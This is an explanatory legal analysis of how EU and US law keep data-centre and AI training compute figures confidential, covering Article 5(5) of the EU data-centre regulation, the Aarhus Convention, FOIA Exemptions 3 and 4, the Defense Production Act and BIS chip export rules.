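In the cases so far, someone has to examine the document, or at least the kind of file it belongs to. Article 5(5) of the 2024 data-centre regulation, which keeps every site's figures confidential, is an attempt to settle the matter in advance. It declares the figures to be "confidential information affecting the commercial interests of operators and owners of data centres", which ties them to the exceptions in Regulation 1049/2001 and in the directive on environmental information that governs national authorities.

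Article 12 of the parent law, the 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, instead requires operators to publish information about their data centres, except where EU or national law protects it as a business secret or as confidential. Recital 6 of the 2024 regulation, as the European Commission adopted it, still directs operators to "make public" the same indicators they send to the database. An authority must therefore withhold figures that the operator is supposed to publish.

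In recital 12, the Commission justifies the clause by citing the directive's protection of business secrets and its provision for a database that is public in aggregate. Both are narrower than the clause. Requiring the Commission to publish totals doesn't forbid it from releasing a single site's figure on request. The exemption for business secrets protects only information that qualifies as a business secret, while the clause covers everything, including a site's name and floor area.

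The European Commission's (2023) first draft, from December 2023, had no such clause and proposed only that the EU database should publish its contents in aggregated form. In the public consultation, which ran from 11 December 2023 to 15 January 2024, Microsoft and DigitalEurope both proposed the same new article. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*, based on research with the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, compares the texts and finds that the Commission adopted the article and a matching recital almost unchanged. DigitalEurope had warned that the database could lead to disclosure "in response to access requests from competitors and NGOs".

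AFP's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026) reports that the Commission denies copying from lobbyists. An official told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of the proposal and that the final text reflected the feedback. The first claim is true only in a narrow sense, because the December draft would have kept individual figures off the public website but didn't tell officials how to answer a request. Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, a post by a group of British barristers, notes in the Commission's favour that it received more than a hundred submissions during the preparatory work and rejected other suggestions from Microsoft and DigitalEurope. The barristers found no detailed official explanation for the clause.

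Landmark Chambers reproduces Microsoft's commercial argument, which was that competitors could use figures for electricity use and data traffic to see where demand was growing and therefore where to invest. That harm is plausible, especially for a company that rents out space in its buildings. But operators report once a year, by 15 May, on the previous calendar year, so the figures would be at least four and a half months old when a competitor saw them. The competitor could also have already observed the construction of the buildings they cover.

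Microsoft's security argument was more specific. An attacker who knew a site's total bandwidth could work out how much traffic would overwhelm it, and frequent traffic statistics would show whether an attack was working. But Microsoft had in mind data at intervals shorter than a month, and the regulation asks for annual figures. Microsoft's concern about secret government sites was stronger, because it was unclear who would decide which of them were exempt.

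Microsoft's argument applied to only some of the figures, but the Commission made all of them confidential. Electricity figures may reveal information about a market, and bandwidth figures may help an attacker, but neither is a reason to keep a town from knowing how much water a data centre takes from its supply.

The clause also binds national authorities, which are often closer to the people requesting records. Schmidt and Joyner revealed that in early 2025 a senior Commission official emailed these authorities to stress that they were "obliged to keep confidential" every figure for an individual site. According to AlgorithmWatch, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the trade association Bitkom have lobbied for similar secrecy in German law, arguing that it needs to be consistent with EU rules.

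### The conflict with environmental law

The Aarhus Convention, an international treaty that the EU joined in 2005, gives people a right to environmental information. Energy and water use almost certainly qualify, as Landmark Chambers argues. Authorities may withhold commercial information under the convention, but only to protect a legitimate economic interest, and they must interpret this exception narrowly and take account of the public interest in disclosure. In an earlier case against the European Community, the treaty's compliance committee said that a significant public interest in disclosure should outweigh a small commercial harm.

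Case C-266/09, *Stichting Natuur en Milieu* (2010), concerned a Dutch authority's refusal to release data on pesticide residues in lettuce. The Court of Justice held that a legislature may set general criteria to help officials balance the interests, but that officials must still weigh them separately for each request. Article 5(5) instead dictates the result without giving officials any criteria.

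The compliance committee reached a similar conclusion in a case about Slovakia, whose nuclear regulator had drawn up a list of information that officials could never release. The list covered information about radioactive waste and facilities that supply water to a power plant. The committee found that Slovakia had breached the convention by declaring "whole categories of environmental information" unconditionally confidential. The Commission will struggle to defend a blanket rule of this kind for the water consumption of data centres if a state can't apply one to nuclear plants.

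Several of the ten scholars whom Schmidt and Joyner consulted criticized the clause. Jerzy Jendrośka, who served on the compliance committee for 19 years, could not recall a comparable case in two decades. Luc Lavrysen, a former president of Belgium's Constitutional Court, called the clause a clear violation of the convention and EU transparency rules. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam said authorities should decide case by case which figures deserve protection.

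The Commission's best defence is to read Article 5(5) more narrowly than its own email did. The clause states that the figures affect commercial interests, but not that those interests always outweigh the public interest in disclosure. Both access laws it cites allow the public interest to prevail over commercial harm, so an official could accept that the exception applies and then weigh one against the other. This reading would bring the clause closer to the Court's case law, but it fits badly with the first sentence of Article 5(5), which requires officials to keep "all information" confidential. Operators would also still not have to prove harm.

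Information on emissions is even harder to withhold. When someone requests information from an EU institution about emissions into the environment, the public interest in disclosure overrides commercial interests, as Transparency International EU's *Where transparency protects the climate* explains. The directive on environmental information likewise bars national authorities from refusing such requests on grounds of commercial confidentiality. If a data-centre figure counts as information on emissions, Article 5(5) therefore offers it almost no lawful protection from disclosure.

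Some of the reported figures come close to being information on emissions. Diesel generators release carbon dioxide and soot on site, and operators must report the energy they generate. A site that drew 500,000 kWh from diesel generators in a year would have emitted roughly 350 tonnes of carbon dioxide, at 0.7 kg per kWh. Total electricity use is harder to classify, because the power station that supplies it may be hundreds of kilometres away. But nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, which is an emission under EU law on industrial pollution. A requester could argue that a site's total energy use, minus the heat it reuses, is the heat it releases into the air or water.

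The Court might not accept that argument. In *Commission v Stichting Greenpeace Nederland* (2016), it interpreted emissions broadly but held that a mere link to them isn't enough. If officials examined the reported figures one by one, they might sort them like this:

| Reported figure | Connection with emissions | Likely case for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Energy from backup generators | Strong, since burning fuel pollutes on site | Weak |
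| Total energy use | Arguable, since most of it becomes heat | Moderate, because it shows demand |
| Refrigerant types | Arguable, if the gases leak | Weak |
| Water intake | Weak, though it is environmental information | Weak, unless it reveals a novel cooling design |
| Backup level of power and cooling | None | Strong on security grounds |
| Floor area | None | Weak, since anyone can estimate it from satellite images |

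The strongest entry in the last column is based on security, but Landmark Chambers points out that the Commission didn't invoke the treaty's security exception. A clause limited to backup levels and similar details would have been far easier to defend.

The environmental rules may also help people who want AI training records. The technical documentation that the AI Office can demand includes a model's energy consumption, which a requester could call environmental information. The example company's 20,000 chips, at 700 watts each for 2,160 hours, would use about 30 million kWh, before cooling and other equipment. The company could object that a competitor who knew the energy use, the type of chip and the length of the run could estimate the number of chips. This is the kind of specific harm that the medicines judgments require, and an official would have to weigh it.

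### Labels, a letter and a complaint

Thirty-five members of the European Parliament wrote to Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, on 19 May 2026 to ask the Commission to delete Article 5(5). They called the clause "unlawful" in an accompanying email, according to *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026). In the letter, they also asked whether the Commission had ever carried out a legal analysis of the clause and how it weighs the public interest when it receives a request.

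The Commission was already revising the regulation to introduce public ratings for individual data centres. Its March draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), kept the secrecy clause but made an exception for information on a site's label, "in the form in which it appears on the label". If the label shows a grade, a requester can see the grade but can't use the exception to obtain the measurement behind it.

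That draft also weakened the security case for the clause. It would exempt sites that exclusively support defence or civil protection from reporting, which partly answers Microsoft's concern about government facilities. It would also drop the data-traffic indicators, because some operators found them hard to report and the label didn't need them. The database would then stop collecting those figures, so nobody could use them to plan an attack.

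The Commission postponed the label's launch in June amid a separate dispute over nuclear power, according to Giordano and Pollet's *EU delays data center sustainability label after heavy criticism* (2026). In *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), the law firm Linklaters says that the revised draft from July displays nuclear energy separately from renewables. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026) followed on 21 September. Parliament and the Council then had two months to scrutinise it before it could enter into force, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026).

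In the July draft, sites receive grades from A to G for two ratios. Power usage effectiveness is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, and an A requires 1.15 or less. Water usage effectiveness is the amount of water used per kilowatt-hour of computing energy. An A requires 0.10 litres or less, and anything above 1.00 litre receives a G. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027.

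Ratios help customers choose between data centres, but neighbours learn little from them about the burden on local supplies. A large site with the best grade could use about ten times as much water as a small site with the worst. For example, a site whose computing equipment draws 80 megawatts on average uses about 700 million kWh a year, so it can take in 70,000 cubic metres of water and still earn an A. A site with an average draw of 0.8 megawatts would get a G if it used just over 7,000 cubic metres.

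In *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026), the Dutch non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports objects that the labels in the published scheme leave out the actual figures for each site's water use, waste heat and strain on the grid. In *Data Centre Silence* (2026), its reporters say they requested the full set of indicators in all 27 member states and a sample from the Commission, and met what they call a wall of silence.

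In late September, the newsroom complained to the treaty's compliance committee, accusing the Commission of choosing ratios over real consumption figures to favour industry, with no technical need to do so. The committee was due to decide in November whether to hear the case, according to *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc also quotes Diego Solier, a conservative member of the European Parliament who works on the EU's plans to expand digital capacity, as saying that transparency "should be the starting point".

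Even a clear victory before the committee wouldn't open the database. The committee can find that the EU has breached the treaty and recommend changes, but it can't annul a regulation or order the release of a document. Its findings do have some effect. *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations* links earlier ones to a 2021 reform of the EU's rules on environmental challenges and to changes in 2025 on state aid. But the complaint behind the 2021 reform dated from 2008, and after a similar wait many of the data centres now under construction could be obsolete.

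A requester whom the Commission refused could get a binding answer sooner by going to the General Court and arguing that Article 5(5) is itself unlawful. The safest argument would probably rest on EU legislation, because the Court of Justice has been reluctant to let litigants use the Aarhus Convention directly against EU acts. The Commission adopted the clause under powers delegated by the Energy Efficiency Directive, and it can't use those powers to contradict the directive or rewrite the access laws that Parliament and the Council passed.

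The clause could also be challenged through national courts. A judge in a member state can't strike down an EU regulation but can ask the Court of Justice whether it is valid, and must ask before refusing to apply it. If any of Lighthouse's 27 national requests is refused, a reporter could appeal, and a judge who doubts that the clause is lawful could refer the question to the Court of Justice.

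## The US Freedom of Information Act and its exemption for business information

US agencies answer requests for compute data under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Anyone can file a request, including a competitor abroad, and the agency must release the requested records unless one of nine exemptions applies. If the requester sues, the agency must prove that an exemption applies. Most of what an AI company reports to BIS or the EIA is business information, so the company will usually rely on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and commercial or financial information that comes from a person and is privileged or confidential.

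### The elements of the exemption

FOIA doesn't define a trade secret, and FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4* explains that courts have used two definitions. The older one, from a legal treatise called the Restatement, covers almost any secret information that gives a business an advantage. In 1983 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, adopted a narrower one, limited to a plan, formula, process or device that is used to make a product and results from innovation or substantial effort. The example company's method of keeping 20,000 chips busy could meet either definition. Its utilisation rate of 40% is a result of the method, so it fits the Restatement definition much better than the narrower one.

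Exemption 4 covers information that isn't a trade secret only if it is commercial or financial, comes from a person, and is confidential or privileged. Privileged information, such as a lawyer's advice, rarely matters for compute data. A "person" can be a company but not a federal agency, so the exemption doesn't normally cover what officials work out for themselves. In *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors* (2010), the Second Circuit appeals court in New York ordered the Federal Reserve to release details of its emergency loans to banks, because it had created that information itself by making the loans. If a BIS analyst estimated the size of a company's cluster from satellite images, the company couldn't use Exemption 4 to keep the estimate secret.

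Courts spent little time on the word "commercial" until *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (Johnstone, 2025), a ruling of the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states. The reporter Will Evans had asked for forms on which federal contractors listed their employees by job category, sex and race. The department withheld 16,755 of these forms because 4,141 contractors objected.

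Judge Anthony Johnstone wrote that information is commercial if someone made it to be sold, or if it describes an exchange of goods or services for profit. Prices, sales statistics, inventories, customer names, lease terms and supply chains qualify, but the contractors' headcounts did not. The department had argued that headcounts reveal capacity. Allied Universal, for example, sells hours of guarding, and how many it can sell depends on how many guards it employs. The court replied that the forms left out wages, schedules and overheads, so the forms were only indirectly connected with the company's sales.

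A cloud company sells hours of computing much as Allied Universal sells hours of guarding. Its chip count shows its capacity, but not how many hours it sold, to whom or at what price. The company could argue that chips are more like inventory than a workforce, and that an earlier court treated the number of animals a company imported as commercial. No court seems to have decided which comparison applies to chips. The customer names that exporters collect for BIS are much safer from disclosure, because courts have long treated customer lists as commercial.

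The government did not ask the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and the ruling became final on 29 December 2025, according to Jackson Lewis' *Ninth Circuit Decision On EEO-1 Reports Is In* (2026). The Department of Labor (2026) released 16,771 forms in February. Companies can't count on other courts to read the exemption more broadly. Requesters may sue in Washington as well as in their home district, and the D.C. Circuit held in 2023, in a case about suppliers of an execution drug, that a tenuous or indirect link with commerce isn't enough for the exemption to apply.

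### How courts came to define "confidential"

In the first years of FOIA, some courts asked whether the government had promised to keep the information secret. The D.C. Circuit replaced that approach in *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974). The court made the candour argument part of its test, treating information as confidential if disclosure would make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future. Information was also confidential if disclosure would substantially harm the submitter's competitive position.

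The same court limited the test in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), which concerned nuclear safety reports that an industry body had volunteered to the regulator. It kept the National Parks test for information that companies had to submit, but treated volunteered information as confidential if they didn't customarily release it to the public. Under that distinction, a data-centre operator could have protected its answers to the EIA's voluntary pilot survey much more easily than its answers to a mandatory one.

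The Supreme Court abandoned both tests in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture for each store's annual food-stamp payments. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* recounts that the agency released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 retailers but withheld the payment figures. After a two-day trial, a judge found the predicted competitive harm speculative and ordered the agency to release the figures. The agency did not appeal, but a grocers' trade association did.

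The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the statute's text does not require competitive harm. "Confidential" meant "private" or "secret" when Congress passed the law in 1966, and the Court held that information qualifies at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The same definition applies whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory. The majority also suggested, in a passage quoted in the Department of Justice's guide to FOIA, that Congress may have wanted to reassure companies so that they would cooperate with federal programmes.

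The grocers had received an assurance of confidentiality, so the Court didn't decide whether one is always necessary. The Department of Justice advises agencies to look for one anyway. The assurance can be express, as in a regulation or a notice on a website, or implied by the agency's long practice of keeping similar records secret. Lower courts have been more favorable to companies. LexBlog reports that judges in Washington have declined to require an assurance in every case.

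If an agency warns that it will publish information, a company that submits it anyway can hardly expect secrecy. In one of the cases LexBlog describes, *The Washington Post v. U.S. Small Business Administration*, the agency had to release borrowers' names and loan amounts because it had told them on the application form that it would. An agency could therefore settle much of the argument over compute data when it designs the form. If BIS included a notice that it would publish the location of each cluster, companies would struggle to argue that Exemption 4 covers the location, unless another law required BIS to keep it secret.

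### The return of harm

Before the Supreme Court removed the harm test from Exemption 4 in *Argus Leader*, Congress had added a separate harm test to FOIA as a whole. For requests made after 30 June 2016, an agency may withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. FOIA Wiki's *Foreseeable Harm Standard* traces the wording to a 2009 memorandum by Attorney General Eric Holder. The newspaper made its request in *Argus Leader* before the amendment, so the Court had no reason to discuss it.

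Trial judges then disagreed about which interest Exemption 4 protects. A court in California thought it protects confidentiality itself, which any disclosure destroys. A court in Washington required that disclosure cause genuine harm to the submitter's business and thereby dissuade others from giving the government similar information.

The Second Circuit took an intermediate position in *Seife v. FDA* (Chin, 2022). Charles Seife, a science writer, wanted the trial reports on Exondys 51, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy that the Food and Drug Administration had approved over the unanimous objections of its reviewers. The agency produced about 45,000 pages with redactions. Judge Denny Chin held that the exemption protects the submitter's commercial or financial interests, reasoning that the 2016 amendment would add nothing if the protected interest were confidentiality itself.

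Seife still lost. Sarepta, the manufacturer, submitted statements from an executive who explained how rivals could use the reports to design their own studies and predict Sarepta's next moves. Seife's expert conceded that some of the results had a "small incremental value to competitors". The court found this evidence sufficient and did not require the company to quantify its loss. Seife also argued that similar information was already public, but he did not specify what had been published by the time of his request.

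The resulting test is easier for companies to meet than the *National Parks* test, because the harm doesn't have to be substantial, but harder than *Argus Leader* alone, because a secret with no commercial use no longer qualifies. For the example company, the executive's statement would have to explain how a rival could use the training figures, for instance to calculate utilisation. A requester should attach any permits and press releases that already contain the same facts.

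However, a requester can't win by showing that the public needs the information. An American official applying Exemption 4, unlike an EU official, doesn't weigh commercial harm against the public interest in disclosure. Chin noted that FOIA has no exception for cases where disclosure would serve public health.

Even when some of a record is exempt, the agency must release any nonexempt part that it can reasonably separate. The D.C. Circuit applied this rule in *Leopold v. Department of Justice* (2024), a case about a monitor's report on the bank HSBC that involved a different exemption. The court sent the case back for closer review of whether releasing parts of the report would cause harm.

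### From request to lawsuit

Suppose a competitor asks the Department of Commerce for a report that the example company has submitted to BIS.

1. The department has 20 working days to decide, and can take ten more in unusual circumstances. Agencies often miss these deadlines.
2. If the department may have to release confidential commercial information, it must notify the company under Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan signed in 1987. It can skip this step if it has already decided to withhold the report or if the information is public.
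3. The company can object in writing and give its reasons.
4. If the department rejects the objection, it must explain why and tell the company when it intends to release the report.
5. The company can sue to stop the release. If the department refuses the request instead, the competitor can appeal within the department and then sue to obtain the report.

A company that doesn't respond to the notice may have its confidential information released. The Department of Labor notified contractors of Evans's request by email, on its website and in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, then released the forms of every contractor that didn't object. An agency with 1,400 survey responses might give notice the same way, and a small data-centre operator could easily miss it.

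Objecting can also delay disclosure. The Department of Labor assigned Evans's request to its contracting office in August 2019 and released the disputed forms in February 2026, though Evans continued to change the request's scope until June 2022.

The Supreme Court established companies' right to sue over the release of their information in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979). Chrysler wanted to stop a defence agency from releasing reports on the company's employment of women and minorities. The Court held that FOIA's exemptions allow agencies to withhold information but don't require them to, so a company can't use FOIA to block a release. But if the release would break another law, the company can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging agency decisions, in what lawyers call a reverse-FOIA suit.

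When a requester sues, the judge decides afresh whether the exemption applies, but when a company sues, the judge normally reviews only the agency's reasoning and the evidence it had at the time. The example company therefore needs to include its engineers' explanation of utilisation in its objection to the agency, rather than save it for court.

### Why the permission works like a duty

Companies in these suits usually invoke the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute older than FOIA. It forbids federal officials to disclose a company's trade secrets, processes, operations or confidential statistical data unless the law authorises them to. An official who breaks it can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. Prosecutions are rare, but companies can cite a violation of the Act as the illegality that *Chrysler* requires.

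In *CNA Financial v. Donovan* (1987), the D.C. Circuit held that the Trade Secrets Act covers at least as much as Exemption 4. An official who finds that the exemption applies to a chip count therefore normally can't choose to release it, although FOIA alone would allow that. The main exception is when a valid regulation authorises disclosure. If the exemption doesn't apply, FOIA requires release, and the Trade Secrets Act doesn't prevent it.

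The 2016 amendment complicates this arrangement because it lets an agency withhold exempt information without showing harm when another law prohibits disclosure. The government can argue that the Trade Secrets Act is such a law, in which case the harm requirement would not apply to anything within Exemption 4.

There are good reasons to doubt it. As Chin pointed out, Congress expressly kept the harm requirement from forcing the release of information protected by a separate withholding statute, but did not do the same for Exemption 4. The argument is also circular, because the Trade Secrets Act forbids only disclosures that the law doesn't authorise, and FOIA arguably authorises the release of anything that would cause no harm. According to *Ctr. for Investigative Reporting v. U.S. Dep't of Labor* (2023), the Department of Justice's summary of the trial court's ruling, the Department of Labor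 relied on the Trade Secrets Act against Evans. Neither Chin nor Johnstone had to decide the point.

### One report, item by item

Suppose the company's report lists 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP of total training compute, 20,000 chips, the site's address and annual energy use of 200 million kWh, and a summary of the model's safety tests. The form included no promise of secrecy or warning of publication, and no special statute applies.

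| Item | Commercial? | Kept private? | Foreseeable harm from release | Case for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total FLOP | Probably, as a fact about how the company developed its product | Varies by developer | Small alone, larger beside the chip count | Fairly strong if unpublished |
| Chip count | Disputed | Often announced | Reveals capacity | Moderate, or very weak once announced |
| Site address | Probably not | Rarely | Little | Very weak |
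| Annual energy use | Disputed | Often, though permits may reveal it | Allows a rough estimate of capacity | Weak to moderate |
| Safety-test summary | Probably | Partly | Depends on the detail | Strong for unpublished methods, weak for published results |

Of these items, the address has the weakest claim to the exemption for business information. Building permits usually contain it, and the Department of Agriculture released hundreds of thousands of shop addresses while fighting to keep the shops' sales secret. The company would have a better argument if it secretly rented space in another firm's building, because the address would then reveal a supplier. Fear of sabotage doesn't make an address commercial, so the agency would need a different exemption to withhold it for security reasons.

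A company can lose its claim to the exemption for a chip count by making the number public, for example if its chief executive tells investors that a cluster has 20,000 chips. An outsider's estimate has less effect because the company hasn't released anything, but a good estimate makes it harder to show that disclosing the official number would cause harm. The same applies to total compute. Meta published the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, so it couldn't claim the exemption for that number, but a rival that hasn't published its own figure still could.

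The total and the chip count are more revealing together. Dividing 6.2 × 10^25 by the combined peak speed of the chips gives the time the run would have taken at full speed:

6.2 × 10^25 ÷ (20,000 × 10^15) = 3.1 million seconds, or about 36 days

A rival that knows only that training runs usually last two to four months can place utilisation between 30% and 60%, and learns little from that range. If the company has also announced that training took 90 days, the rival can calculate the exact figure, 40%. The company should include this calculation in its objection to persuade the agency to release only one of the two numbers.

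Energy use would reveal the number of chips less precisely. At 700 watts each, 20,000 chips running all year would use about 123 million kWh, and other equipment and cooling would use the rest of the 200 million. A rival that assumed this overhead added 50% to 100% to the chips' consumption would estimate between 16,000 and 22,000 chips. The company could argue that revealing this would cause commercial harm, but a court in the Ninth Circuit might still find the link with sales too indirect, as one did with the contractors' headcounts.

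The company might cite a ruling on the meat producer Tyson. According to a summary by the legal website law.co, a court treated Tyson's emissions data and accounting methods as commercial because they were the basis for developing a product and setting it apart. An AI company could make a similar argument if it sold its model as unusually efficient, but not if it only had a large electricity bill.

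The safety summary would need the most careful redaction. Courts have treated records of a product's safety as commercial, and unpublished test methods could save a rival months of work. But many developers publish test results when they release a model, and the company can't claim the exemption for information it has already published.

An embarrassing result that the company left out is harder to classify. Under *National Parks*, the D.C. Circuit counted only harm from competitors' use of the information, not harm from bad publicity. Chin's broader reference to commercial interests might cover the loss of customers who read about a failed test, but that question didn't arise in *Seife*.

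### Exemptions in the 2026 AI bills

Two House bills from 2026 would spare AI companies this process for some of their reports. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), introduced by Representative Nathaniel Moran, would require certain developers to notify the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of events such as the theft of model weights. Everything they submitted under it would be exempt from FOIA and from state and local records laws. The exemption would cover site addresses as well as test methods, and nobody would have to show that disclosure would cause harm.

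The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has a narrower exemption. Its sponsors are the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations to assess their safety measures, and it would exempt the assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials that reach the Department of Commerce from FOIA. Developers would have to publish redacted versions of the reports.

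The bill also provides for confidential reports of serious safety incidents. It would limit access to officials who need to see the reports, but its FOIA exemption doesn't mention these reports. A chip count could therefore be exempt under the bill if it appeared in the documents underlying an assessment, but in an incident report it would have to pass the tests of Exemption 4 to be withheld.

Even the exemption for assessments may be flawed. Since 2009, FOIA has required any new statute that lets agencies withhold records to cite Exemption 3, the paragraph that recognises such statutes. Moran's bill cites it, but Obernolte's refers only to FOIA in general. A requester could therefore argue that Obernolte's clause is ineffective, though a court might well decide that Congress had made its intent clear enough.

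Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would create an expert board that could close its meetings to discuss proprietary business information or anything that FOIA already exempts. Closing a meeting would not exempt the documents discussed there, so whether a company's compute figures could be withheld would still depend on Exemption 4 or another existing exemption.

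## Confidentiality clauses in US federal surveys and export controls

A company that relies on Exemption 4 has to defend each item separately, and it will probably lose on some, such as a site's address. It can avoid that argument if the agency collected the information under a withholding statute, a law that forbids its release and that FOIA recognises through Exemption 3. Three of these laws matter most for compute data. The Defense Production Act protects answers to BIS's industry surveys, and the Export Control Reform Act protects export licence files for chips. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) protects answers to statistical surveys, including the one the EIA has proposed for data centres.

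### How Exemption 3 works

A statute qualifies under Exemption 3 if it leaves officials no discretion about withholding, sets particular criteria for withholding, or refers to particular types of information to be withheld. Congress adopted this wording in 1976, a year after the Supreme Court accepted, in *FAA Administrator v. Robertson*, a law that gave the aviation agency broad discretion to keep reports secret. Statutes passed since 2009 must also cite the exemption.

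In court, the agency only has to show that the statute qualifies and that the record falls within it. It doesn't have to prove that a figure is commercial or that the company kept it private, and the harm test Congress added to FOIA in 2016 doesn't apply. If the example company gives an agency its site address, chip count and safety tests under such a statute, all three get the same protection. The agency can normally refuse to release its copy of the chip count even if the company's chief executive has told investors the number.

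The D.C. Circuit held in *CNA Financial* that the Trade Secrets Act isn't a withholding statute under FOIA Exemption 3. To protect companies' data under that exemption, Congress has to write a more specific clause into the law under which the agency collects the data.

### The Defense Production Act and the 2024 AI survey

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support the national defence. BIS used this power on 26 January 2024, when it sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing or planning powerful AI models. President Biden had ordered the collection three months earlier in Executive Order 14110. In September 2024, BIS proposed to replace the one-off survey with permanent quarterly reporting.

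Under the proposed reporting process, a company would email BIS each quarter about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to fix incomplete answers and seven days to reply to follow-up questions. A company that had reported once would have to keep filing until it had gone seven quarters in a row with nothing to report.

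Besides computing power, BIS would have asked companies how they protected their training runs against sophisticated attackers, who owned and held the model weights, and what they had found in red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. These included tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Executive Order 14110 also required companies to report the location and total computing power of every large cluster.

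BIS expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated that new respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. If all 15 were new, that would be about 333 hours each. Voltgrid News calculated that the EIA expects a response to its data-centre survey to take less than nine hours. BIS's files would have contained the six-month plans of nearly every leading American developer. BIS called this information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it, though it proposed to receive the first notice by ordinary email.

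BIS promised to treat everything companies submitted as confidential under section 705(d) of the Act. That section forbids anyone to publish or disclose information that the President deems confidential or that the company has asked the government to keep confidential. Anyone who wilfully violates it faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

The President can lift the secrecy by determining that withholding the information is contrary to the interest of the national defence. The clause doesn't require the President to warn the company or hear its objections first. For example, if a foreign government stole a model's weights, the President could decide that allies needed to know which cluster had held them. The company might learn of the decision only afterwards.

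This override could also give a requester an argument under Exemption 3, since the President has some discretion over what to withhold. The clause probably qualifies anyway because it sets a criterion for using that discretion, the interest of the national defence. A requester could make a better argument that the clause is too broad, because it protects whatever a company asks the government to keep secret and isn't limited to a particular type of information. A court might still find that the clause covers only information obtained under section 705, which is a fairly definite category.

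Section 705(d) restricts disclosure but not the government's own use of the data. BIS conducts its industry surveys at the request of other agencies, including the Department of Defense and NASA, so a company should expect officials outside BIS to read its answers. BIS also enforces export controls, and the clause does not stop it from opening an investigation based on a survey answer that mentions a suspicious cluster abroad.

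President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. The revocation removed the instruction on which BIS had based its proposal, but it didn't repeal section 705 or end the protection for the answers companies gave in 2024. A later president could order a similar survey without new legislation, as long as section 705 was in force.

That condition matters because section 705 is one of the Act's temporary provisions, which Congress has to renew. The 2018 renewal ran until 30 September 2025, so BIS can compel answers to a new survey only under a later extension. A lapse could also make it unclear whether older answers remain confidential. The D.C. Circuit faced a similar problem in *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. Department of Commerce* (2003), after the confidentiality clause in an earlier export-control law had expired. The court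 still let the department withhold licensing records, because Congress had shown that it wanted the protection to continue. A company could cite that ruling if someone requested its 2024 answers during a lapse, but it would need similar evidence of what Congress intended.

### Chip licences and the names of customers

BIS now collects customer data under a different law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its secrecy clause, 50 USC 4820(h), covers information that BIS obtains through licence applications, reporting requirements and enforcement. The clause expressly cites Exemption 3, as Congress has required of new secrecy clauses since 2009.

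Until November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had little reason to ask who was renting chips over a network. BIS decided in 2009 that cloud computing fell outside export controls and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), narrows that exception and requires chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership.

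Suppose an American exporter wants to send chips to a data centre in Norway that will rent 1,000 of them to a company whose parent is in Shenzhen. At about 16,000 units of processing performance per chip, the tenant would have access to about 16 million units, above the threshold of 12 million, so the exporter needs a licence. Its application would probably name the data centre, the tenant and the tenant's parent, and state how much capacity the tenant would receive. The secrecy clause covers all these facts, even though the tenant didn't submit them and may not know that BIS has them.

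The operator can't avoid the licence by dividing the chips between two buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up capacity across linked data centres, meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. If one building held 600 chips and another held 400, neither would reach the threshold alone, but together they would exceed it. An operator may have to describe its network in detail to show that two sites aren't linked, and a saboteur could learn more from that description than from the chip count.

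BIS will also receive reports about exports that don't need a licence. The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts chips for companies with American headquarters if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Because the secrecy clause covers required reports as well as applications, a competitor can't use FOIA to find out how many chips an American cloud company has sent to Malaysia. The exporter's background research on its customers isn't an agency record until BIS obtains a copy.

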